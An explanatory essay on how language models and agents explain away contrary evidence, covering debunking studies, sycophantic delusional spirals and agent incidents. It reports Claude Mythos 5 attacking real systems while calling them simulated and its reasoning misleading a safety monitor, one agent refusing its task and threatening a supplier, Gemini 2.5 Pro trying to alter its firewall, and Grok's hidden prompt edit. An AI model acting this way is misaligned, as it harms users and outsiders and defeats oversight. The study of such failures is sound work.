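DebunkBot could draw on decades of evidence about the Moon landings. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could argue as well when the facts were still emerging. They recruited Americans who suspected a plot behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Within days of each event, some participants discussed their suspicions with one of Google's Gemini models, instructed to change their minds. Others either read a list of 15 facts or debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

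In both experiments, people's belief in their own theory fell about 7 points more after the conversation about the event than after the one about pets. It also fell about 6 points more after the conversation about the event than after the list of facts, so the conversation had an effect beyond that of the basic information.

The researchers had GPT-4o classify each sentence Gemini wrote by its strategy. In the conversations about the man who shot Trump, whose motives were almost entirely unknown to the public, Gemini relied less on facts than models had in earlier conversations about well-known theories. It put more emphasis on what nobody knew yet and pointed out that incomplete disclosure doesn't prove a cover-up. It also asked more questions, such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" That question is close to Napolitano's test, since a person with a self-sealing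 belief could not name any evidence that would challenge it.

But Gemini, like GPT-4o, was following instructions. The researchers had told it to dissuade people and given it a summary that separated confirmed facts, disproved rumours and open questions. They accept that an unfolding event could turn out to involve a real conspiracy. A model with these instructions might well argue against a true theory too, at least at first. The experiments show that a model can argue openly from evidence, but both used cases where the evidence didn't point to a plot.

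In 34 conversations about Kirk, Gemini denied that he had been murdered. The killing took place after its training data ended, but its instructions described it, and Gemini could search the web. It kept an outdated belief despite direct evidence, much like the models that showed belief entrenchment. Whether its reasoning was self-sealing depends on how it explained the reports of Kirk's death. It would have been self-sealing, like a conspiracy theorist's, if Gemini had treated those reports as more of the misinformation it was supposed to correct.

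The conversations had little clear effect on what people believed about later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, participants who had discussed the first attempt with Gemini were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. But participants who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious of a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later. If conspiracy beliefs strongly supported one another, weakening one should have weakened the next more consistently.

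### Conspiracist personas in products

A company can also request the style. The website of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, exposed the instructions for several of its personas on 18 August 2025, according to the OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025). 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes the instructions for a "crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on the forum 4chan and watches videos from Infowars, a conspiracy broadcaster. The persona is "suspicious of everything", sincerely believes it is right, and asks follow-up questions to keep the user engaged. Social Media Today described the persona as still in development, so it may never have reached the public.

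The quoted instructions set the persona's tone, sources and confidence but don't cover how it should treat evidence against its theories. A model playing the part would have to draw on its training for that. If a user showed it photographs of the Moon landing sites and it replied that NASA had faked the pictures, that would be good evidence that the model had learned to associate self-sealing replies with this kind of character. It wouldn't show that the model reasons this way without the persona.

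Earlier in 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to tell it to take the theory of a "white genocide" seriously. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI essentially confirmed this. Unlike people who choose a conspiracist persona, Grok's users hadn't asked for one and couldn't see the instruction. A researcher who gave Grok a conspiracy questionnaire at that time could easily have mistaken the effect of the edited prompt for something the model had learned in training.

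## Can a model and a user build a sealed theory together?

A chatbot can help someone build a conspiracy theory without a conspiracist persona or a hidden instruction. If the user voices a suspicion and the chatbot goes along with it, the two can arrive, over a long conversation, at a theory that neither stated at the beginning. Journalists call the worst cases "AI psychosis", and researchers often call them delusional spirals. Most studies of these cases record how often the chatbot agrees with the user. That doesn't show whether the theory is self-sealing, which depends on how the user and chatbot treat evidence against it.

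### How the loop works

Suppose the resident from the mayor example has a credence of 0.127 in the plot after the inquiry clears everyone. They tell a chatbot that the inquiry seemed rushed. The chatbot praises the observation and adds that the head of the inquiry once worked for the city. The resident treats the reply as confirmation from an independent source. If they think the detail is three times as likely with a plot as without one, their credence rises to about 0.30.

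But the chatbot mentioned a suspicious detail because the resident sounded suspicious. If it would have been just as likely to mention one about an honest inquiry, the detail is not evidence and the credence should stay at 0.127. The resident has counted their own suspicion twice, once as theirs and once as the chatbot's. The detail is now part of the conversation, so the chatbot's next reply can build on it.

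Such a conversation can leave out contrary evidence because neither the resident nor the chatbot mentions it. The resident might still change their mind on hearing it elsewhere. Suppose a friend tells them that a mechanic found worn brakes in the mayor's car, and they mention this to the chatbot. If the chatbot replies that the mechanic depends on city contracts, it has explained the evidence away with an auxiliary hypothesis.

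The chatbot can therefore agree with a suspicion, add new claims to it, or supply reasons to dismiss anyone who doubts it. Only the last of these is self-sealing reasoning by the chatbot. If the chatbot merely agrees and the resident decides that the mechanic is lying, the self-sealing reasoning is the resident's.

### Questions from a curious user

Kate FitzGerald and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology studied how such a conversation might begin. Posing as a "casually curious" person who had heard a rumour at a barbecue, they put scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories to now-outdated versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok.

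*Supplementary Materials for "Just Asking Questions"* lists neutral questions, such as "Who killed John F. Kennedy?", and others that assume a plot, such as "Why did the CIA kill John F. Kennedy?" A chatbot that answers the CIA question without challenging it has agreed with the theory, and any motive it suggests is a new claim. All the chatbots were willing to speculate about who else might have been involved in Kennedy's death, but they were much firmer about theories with racist or antisemitic elements. The chatbots were asked for information about plots and weren't given evidence against them, so they had little opportunity to explain such evidence away.

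### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to ask whether the loop could mislead someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly. Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts with a credence of 0.5. Each round of conversation has four steps:

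1. The user voices an opinion. If her credence that vaccines are dangerous is 0.3, she says they are dangerous 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
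4. The user revises her credence, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact that supports the falsehood multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the odds start even, twelve more facts for the falsehood than against it would raise them to about 130 to 1, a credence of just over 99%.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of replies that were sycophantic from 0 to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in about half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made up facts at random misled fewer simulated users at every level.

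The researchers then allowed the sycophantic chatbot to report only true facts. It misled fewer users, but still more than an impartial chatbot did. The model's own numbers show why. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot can truthfully support her unless both facts favour safety, so it does so with a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. When she says they are safe, it reports a fact against safety only if it has nothing else, with a probability of 0.4², or 0.16. If q is her credence in the falsehood, the probability that the next reply supports it is:

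P = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This probability passes 0.5 when q reaches about 0.71. Beyond that point, a chatbot that never lies will usually push her further from the truth. An impartial chatbot would report a fact supporting the falsehood only 40% of the time, whatever she believed.

### When the user knows about the bias

The user in these simulations reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Real users sometimes recognize that it isn't. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions continued.

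In another set of simulations, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. She was misled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the rate fell because constant flattery is easy to notice. A chatbot that selected which true facts to present misled this user more often than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

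However, the danger to a well-informed user is small. If she starts at 0.5 and understands how the chatbot chooses its replies, Bayes' rule implies that she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered equally likely at the start. The large effects in the study therefore depend on the user's mistake about the chatbot. Real people probably fall between the two simulated users, since they may suspect flattery without knowing how it affects which facts they see.

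Neither the chatbot nor the user in the model reasons in a self-sealing way. The user misses contrary facts because the chatbot doesn't report them, but she accepts any she does see. A chatbot that also gave her reasons to distrust those facts could do more damage, much as assuming that the inquiry was captured protected the theory of a plot in the mayor example.

### Conversations that went wrong

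*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages supplied by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their relatives. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Many participants believed the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a scientific breakthrough, and some thought someone was watching them. The researchers used a Gemini model to label each message for 28 kinds of behaviour.

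The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. They also added claims of their own, and 37.5% of their messages attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. One user believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and a chatbot compared them to Einstein.

One of the 28 labels covers explaining away counterevidence, including through ad hoc excuses and claims that no evidence could disprove. In an example from the researchers' guidelines, a test of a user's idea fails and the chatbot replies that they are "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". That excuse could be reasonable after one failed test, but it would become self-sealing if every later failure only led to another phase.

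Another conversation came closer to a conspiracy theory. The user believed that the chatbot was conscious and being tormented, but also showed it articles and accounts from acquaintances that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress". Its reasoning would have been fully self-sealing if it had attributed the articles to the people supposedly suppressing the discovery, but the researchers' brief summary doesn't include the chatbot's reasons for dismissing the evidence.

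In Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, Jared Moore says chatbots often dismiss counterevidence, but the study gives little indication of how often. To check Gemini's labels, people read 20 messages for each behaviour, ten of which Gemini had originally flagged. For explaining away counterevidence, none of the 20 messages was judged by a majority of readers to show the behaviour. Gemini also flagged none of them under the strict cutoff that the researchers adopted, so its perfect agreement with the readers covers only messages that didn't show the behaviour.

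### Who keeps the theory going?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same collection of messages to study how the user and chatbot influenced each other. Their statistical model uses earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether the next message will endorse one. Each earlier message has an initial effect, which then fades. Effects are measured in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.

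| Influence | Initial strength | Replies until it halves | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longer and added up to 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that its next message will endorse a delusion. A version of the statistical model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the data significantly worse.

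This suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that has endorsed a theory may keep endorsing it without further encouragement. Kumaran and colleagues found something similar when Gemma could see its own earlier answer. But the same pattern could appear without either side influencing the other if the conversation stays on one subject, since one message about a secret discovery is likely to follow another. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes could affect their results. They also modelled only endorsements, so we can't tell from their analysis what happened when a chatbot corrected the user.

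Both studies used conversations from people who felt harmed, many of whom belonged to a support group. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Someone who dropped a strange idea after a chatbot challenged it would have had little reason to take part. Researchers can therefore use the logs to study how a spiral develops, but not to estimate how common spirals are or to identify which habits distinguish these chatbots from those in long, harmless conversations.

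### Giving the same conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 of these users. Each model was given an excerpt up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which GPT-5.1 then judged. Team members had read the excerpts to confirm that each contained the behaviour it was meant to test. The table covers three of the behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each one.

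| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed great significance | Dismissed counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 54.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 6.9 |

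These columns correspond only roughly to agreeing, adding claims and dismissing doubt. Calling an idea historic is one kind of new claim, but no column counts new details about a plot. Dismissing counterevidence is also broader than self-sealing reasoning, because a model can dismiss a fact without giving a reason.

Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions about equally often, but Gemini dismissed counterevidence nearly twice as often. A test that measured only agreement with delusions would have missed this difference. GPT-5.4's 0.2% is about one reply out of more than 400.

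Comparing the new models with the original chatbots exaggerates the improvement. Moore and colleagues had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of its new ones. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test left out. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies with GPT-4o's new ones is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

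Adding 100 earlier messages to a conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for similar behaviour in the chatbot's earlier replies. Delusional behaviour here includes endorsing delusions and claiming to be conscious. The increase fits the loop, in which the accumulated theory becomes the context for the next answer.

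But the test couldn't reproduce the loop between user and model. After each reply, Moore and colleagues returned to the original conversation, so the user never reacted to what the new model had written. If the new model challenged the user, its next reply still had to continue a conversation in which the old chatbot had agreed.

Some of the failures may have another explanation. In its written reasoning, one Qwen model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be conscious "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story. This is different from explaining evidence away, but a user who takes the story literally may not notice the difference.

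### Simulated believers

Replacing the user with another model lets the conversation change direction. In Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech published in 2025, the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may pursue conspiracy theories or wild ideas. Each tested model has 30 conversations of 20 turns with the seeker, and another model scores its replies. In the first results, reported in The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 scored 87 for safety and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. The safety score combines several behaviours, so a low score doesn't show whether a model invented evidence, flattered the seeker or dismissed doubters.

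*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. Some involved referential delusions, in which a person believes that unrelated events carry a message for them. The models tended to support the delusions instead of challenging them. The paper scored whether models confirmed delusions, enabled harm or offered help, but not whether they explained away contrary evidence.

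The results also depend on who the simulated user is. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet, which had scored poorly on Spiral-Bench, did well with a different set of simulated users. A simulated user has no friends to consult and no memory of life before the conversation, so contrary evidence rarely comes up unless the script or the tested model introduces it. Researchers could learn more by having the simulated user raise a strong objection halfway through and recording how the model explains it.

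### What developers changed

After reports of harm, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would make ChatGPT more empathetic, direct people to outside help and send some conversations to human reviewers. These changes were for people in crisis and might not stop ChatGPT from supporting a calm user's conspiracy theory.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 56 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Five of the 14 opening messages were about conspiracies, and two people graded every turn. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o. Both models behaved differently through the API, the direct connection that programmers and most automated tests use. One model's behaviour through the API also changed markedly within two months, though its name stayed the same.

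OpenAI's models didn't improve steadily. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the rate fell sharply only with GPT-5.4. Developers' safety tests may not match what users experience. According to *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI tests the model without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. This helps isolate the model's own behaviour, but when someone has discussed the same plot with ChatGPT for weeks, the responses also depend on those safeguards and on any memory of earlier conversations.

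## Do agents explain away the facts while they work?

An agent can build up a false theory without a user's encouragement, because it keeps rereading its own notes and acting on its earlier conclusions. Several agents have done this where outsiders could watch. One blamed its own mistakes on sabotage, and another thought the real internet was a simulation. What they wrote and did was recorded, so we can see how they treated contrary evidence, which most of the experiments so far did not show.

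### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile adversary

The AI Village is a public experiment in which the organisation AI Digest gives a group of agents goals to pursue over days or weeks. Each agent has its own computer, a lasting memory and access to a group chat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025 and often struggled with its tools.

*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by two outside observers, Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes how Gemini mistook its own errors for faults in the system. It once tried to click a chat icon that didn't exist and opened the calculator instead, which became known as the "chat-to-calculator bug". It also led the other agents in a week of debugging, during which they recorded 26 bugs. On day 252 of the experiment, the Village's director told the agents that most of their problems were user error. Gemini accepted this and wrote in its memory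 that its bugs were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was blaming an enemy. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes the agent's "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which claimed "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, Gemini had recorded hostile attacks 58 times in a week when the other agents were playing text adventure games. It was also trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto. It believed the adversary had blocked its connection.

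When Gemini searched the web for a tool to change its firewall, it got ordinary results, which showed that the connection worked and should have counted against a blockade. Gemini instead concluded that the adversary was filtering by keyword and that a specific enough search could get through. This is self-sealing reasoning in the strict sense, because Gemini would have taken a failed search as confirmation of the blockade and took a successful one as information about how the blockade worked.

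On 22 June the organisers asked all the other agents to help, while staying "true to what you think is logical and real". Several urged Gemini to leave the firewall alone. GPT-5.4 checked the network and found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had noticed were normal firewall behaviour. The agents also persuaded Gemini to run two simple tests, fetching a web page from the command line and simulating a software installation. Both succeeded. Gemini announced that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis" and formally retracted its belief in the adversary. The organisers say the agents needed only nine minutes to change its mind.

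By Napolitano's standard, the belief was not insulated, since ordinary tests overturned it. It had lasted because Gemini hadn't run them, much as the models in Wason's game rarely proposed a test that could prove them wrong. But Gemini may have changed its mind because of the tests, because many other agents were telling it that it was mistaken, or both. Kumaran and colleagues found that models give too much weight to disagreement.

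Accounts of what happened next differ. AI Village reports that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, but that "everything is now a bug". AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a late-2026 profile written by another Claude model, says the retraction "didn't hold for long". Both could be right if Gemini remembered the correction but kept blaming its tools. That November it misread a list and panicked, thinking its code repositories had vanished. It also reported that a website's search was "completely broken", then admitted that its own testing was at fault. The profile doesn't mention an adversary in either case.

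### Suspicion among agents

Gemini's beliefs spread to other agents. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched several Claude models accept its bug reports and stop attempting tasks they could have done. At various times, agents came to believe that the staff were gaslighting them, and on one occasion that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months. Each repeated bug report looked to the other agents like independent confirmation, although the reports often had the same source.

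A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, responded to correction differently. When the director said that Gemini models were prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs, the model asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. This was a fair test, like Chadwick's check on Pettersson's laboratory. The bugs did not reappear, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted that they weren't real. But it recorded in its memory that it had debunked them itself, and left out the director's warning, which had been right.

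Sometimes the agents had good reason to suspect one another. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a contest in which the agents built a computer game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and anyone who rolled a 1 had to slip references to eggs into the game without the others noticing. Each agent therefore had a one in six chance of being a saboteur on any given day.

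GPT-5 had technical problems and said little, which made the others suspicious. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written. All the other agents voted with DeepSeek-V3.2 to remove GPT-5, which was never a saboteur.

DeepSeek had mistaken a coincidence for a deliberate pattern. A script contains many blank spaces, and someone free to choose how to read them can find almost any short word. DeepSeek could have tested its method on a script by an agent it trusted. If "EGG" turned up there too, the pattern would have been worthless as evidence. The vote ended the episode but did not correct DeepSeek's belief.

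### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was no longer 2024. BusinessGhana (2025) attributes the model's error to training data that stopped in 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it replied that they were AI-generated fakes, accused him of trying to trick it, and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. According to Karpathy's account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, it also argued that real Wikipedia entries were fabricated.

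Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news, wrote "my internal clock was wrong" and apologised for gaslighting him.

Some of this caution was reasonable, because a user can forge a pasted article far more easily than the results of a live search. The search gave the model evidence that didn't depend on the user it suspected. But the model had little reason to be so sure it was 2024. People use a model only after its training ends, often for a year or more, so it should expect the date to be later than its latest data. The "dead giveaways" were a worse mistake, because the model was finding signs of forgery in genuine material.

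If the belief had been completely sealed, the model would have kept it by calling the search results fake too. Karpathy also thought he might have been using an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, so the released model may have behaved differently.

An older model made the same mistake without accusing anyone. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user describes how Gemini 2.5 noticed dates from 2025 and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, it apologised for its "complete error", then described April 2025 as "only about a year from now". It had stopped blaming the clock but still assumed the year was 2024.

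In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro also sometimes treated genuine search results as satire, fiction or part of a test, according to people who read summaries of its reasoning on routine news questions. It usually still gave a sensible answer. In the AI Village, Kozobarich and Horwitz saw it suspect that it was in a test and describe its surroundings as a "simulated 2025".

The belief that everything is a test is much easier to defend against contrary evidence than a belief about the year. A news report can show that it isn't 2024, but a test's designers could have written that report. The designers play the role of a conspiracy theory's plotters, who can make anything look real, but test designers often do exist, unlike most imagined plotters.

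### A two-dollar fee becomes a crime

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and told a second agent to fill the machine. The researchers ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, but in its shortest run it sold nothing.

In that run, Claude assumed its order had arrived when the expected delivery date came. The second agent reported that there was nothing to stock. Waiting a few hours or checking again would have solved the problem, but Claude decided the system had failed. It also misremembered the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the business, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. It then announced that it was closing the business.

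The simulation kept charging the fee, which was evidence that the business was still open, but Claude decided that someone was stealing from a closed account. It wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When it received an automatic reminder to continue its mission, it refused because "only crimes are occurring". After another reminder, it listed attempts to continue the mission as possible criminal activity. Claude was treating the reminders as further evidence of the crime, when they were further evidence that the business was open. It eventually stopped replying, still holding $476, and never corrected its mistake.

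Claude 3.5 Haiku instead blamed a supplier, which it wrongly believed had taken its money without sending the goods. It had checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived. It called the supplier's reply "deliberately evasive" and sent a series of threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The one-second notice demanded $30,926.50. It kept sending threats until the daily fees had used up its money.

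Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar mistake. It had decided that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an old delivery email, noticed from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and started selling again. It hadn't blamed anyone for the failure, so it had no theory that would make it distrust the email's sender.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer agents handle much longer tasks. Overfull memory doesn't explain the failures, because Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between when a model's memory filled up and when it stopped selling.

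### The real internet as a simulation

The best-documented cases, none of which involves a villain, come from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). It examined four incidents in which Claude models affected real outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

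Claude Mythos 5 began by assuming that everything it could reach was simulated. When it found many real websites, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When real companies' security scanners reacted to its actions, it treated the reactions as scripted parts of the exercise. It once noted that something "smells like the REAL internet", but dismissed the idea in the next step. The episode ended only when the session ran out of time.

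An unreleased research model ran a series of tests to find out whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the same moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of each model, without the rest of the record, and compared their judgements with what the original models had written.

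| | Claude Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model took the evidence as real | 1% | 31% |
| Original model took it as simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Original model found it ambiguous | not reported | 24% |
| Original model took no position | 27% | 7% |
| Separate copy took it as real | 79% | 66% |

The research model's figures cover only the period when its reasoning was about whether the internet was real, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Some of the gap between originals and copies is reasonable, because the original models had an instruction saying there was no internet access, which gave them a reason to expect a simulation. The copies didn't have that instruction.

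That instruction can't explain how Mythos 5's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By step 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so in only about 15%, although it had by then seen more signs of the real internet.

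When Mythos 5 acknowledged a small chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it dropped the doubt and expressed certainty in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to 1 or 2%, though the question contained no new evidence.

However, the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation may not have driven its actions. At one decision point, stronger signs of reality raised the share of replies in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet reliably made it abandon its original plan, and in 22% of those trials it looked for a simulated way to carry on. People who discount evidence usually do so to keep a belief, but Mythos 5 may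 have been using the simulation as an excuse to continue what it was doing.

In July, Anthropic concluded, largely from the models' own statements, that they attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that conclusion, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It also looked for signs of hidden doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, one tool detected an internal signal that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces made-up results.

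The explanation misled another model. A monitoring system that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Newer Claude models seem less prone to this. Anthropic ran 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each, and scored the replies from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and several older models did worse. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. Training probably accounts for some of the difference, since a version of Mythos 5 with more varied alignment training averaged 2.8. That training included tasks that rewarded accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible.

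### Models have reasons to suspect a test

Developers do put models in staged settings. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations and that its models may therefore assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Attackers also plant deceptive text in web pages and documents to take control of agents, so a model that believed everything it read would be dangerous. Both practices give models a reason to be suspicious, and the resident's theory about the mayor had no comparable support.

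How far this excuses Mythos 5 depends on how realistic simulations usually are. Suppose a model begins with a credence of 0.95 that its environment is simulated (S), because its instructions say so. Suppose also that 5% of simulations contain a convincing copy of the internet, and that the real internet always looks convincing. If the model finds a convincing internet (E), Bayes' rule gives:

P(S | E) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.49

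The model should then consider the question open. If half of all simulations contained such a copy, its credence that it was in a simulation would fall only to about 0.90, which still leaves a one in ten chance of harming real people. But while mock websites are common in training, a copy of the internet with working companies that react to the model is far more elaborate. Each new sign that the setting is real requires a more elaborate simulation, so the model's credence should keep falling. Mythos 5 assumed these additions without counting them as reasons to doubt that it was in a simulation.

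Suspicion is warranted only if one looks for evidence that could weaken it. The research model did look for such evidence, though it misread what it found. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

The defence is strongest for Gemini 3's distrust of pasted articles, since users do forge documents, and for DeepSeek's initial suspicion of GPT-5, since the game did have saboteurs. It hardly helps Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Digest accepts that some of the model's difficulties with typing and browsing were real, but they were not evidence that an intelligent enemy was causing them.

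### Plotters or mistaken assumptions?

Five of these agents imagined that someone was deceiving or harming them. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed it had an adversary, Gemini 3 accused Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a thief, Haiku threatened a supplier and DeepSeek accused GPT-5. In the two vending cases, the agents blamed someone late, to explain the results of an ordinary mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to account for a fee that shouldn't have existed if the business was closed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's theory also grew out of its own errors, which it first blamed on bugs. An agent that is unwilling to question one of its earlier steps may end up imagining a plot even without a conspiratorial outlook.

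Gemini 2.5's explanation for the dates was only a mistaken assumption, and Claude Opus 4.7 also made one in another of Anthropic's incidents. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned this. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the model mostly held back. Its failure to look for contrary evidence was careless but not self-sealing.

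Mythos 5 falls between these groups. It imagined that people had staged its whole world but didn't attribute harmful intent to them, so it showed little sign of conspiracy mentality. Yet it reinterpreted contrary evidence more persistently than most of the agents that imagined enemies. Conspiracy mentality and this kind of reinterpretation can occur separately in models, as they can in people.

### How much can a few cases show?

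People publish transcripts like these because they are funny or alarming. Karpathy's account describes one conversation, and the FBI email comes from the worst of five runs. By late 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had used its computer in more than 10,000 sessions, and observers quote only a few of them. Most of the cases involve models from Google or Anthropic, but this doesn't show that other developers' models are less prone to explaining away facts. Backlund and Petersson report that OpenAI's o3-mini, in its worst run, also assumed its goods had arrived when they were still on the way, then lost its way trying to find someone who could fix the problem.

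We also have almost no information about how often agents reason this way. *AutoVend* (2026) describes newer business simulations, including a version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, but notes that such tests judge agents mainly by their financial results. An agent that lost money through bad pricing could therefore get the same score as one that lost it while reporting imaginary crimes.

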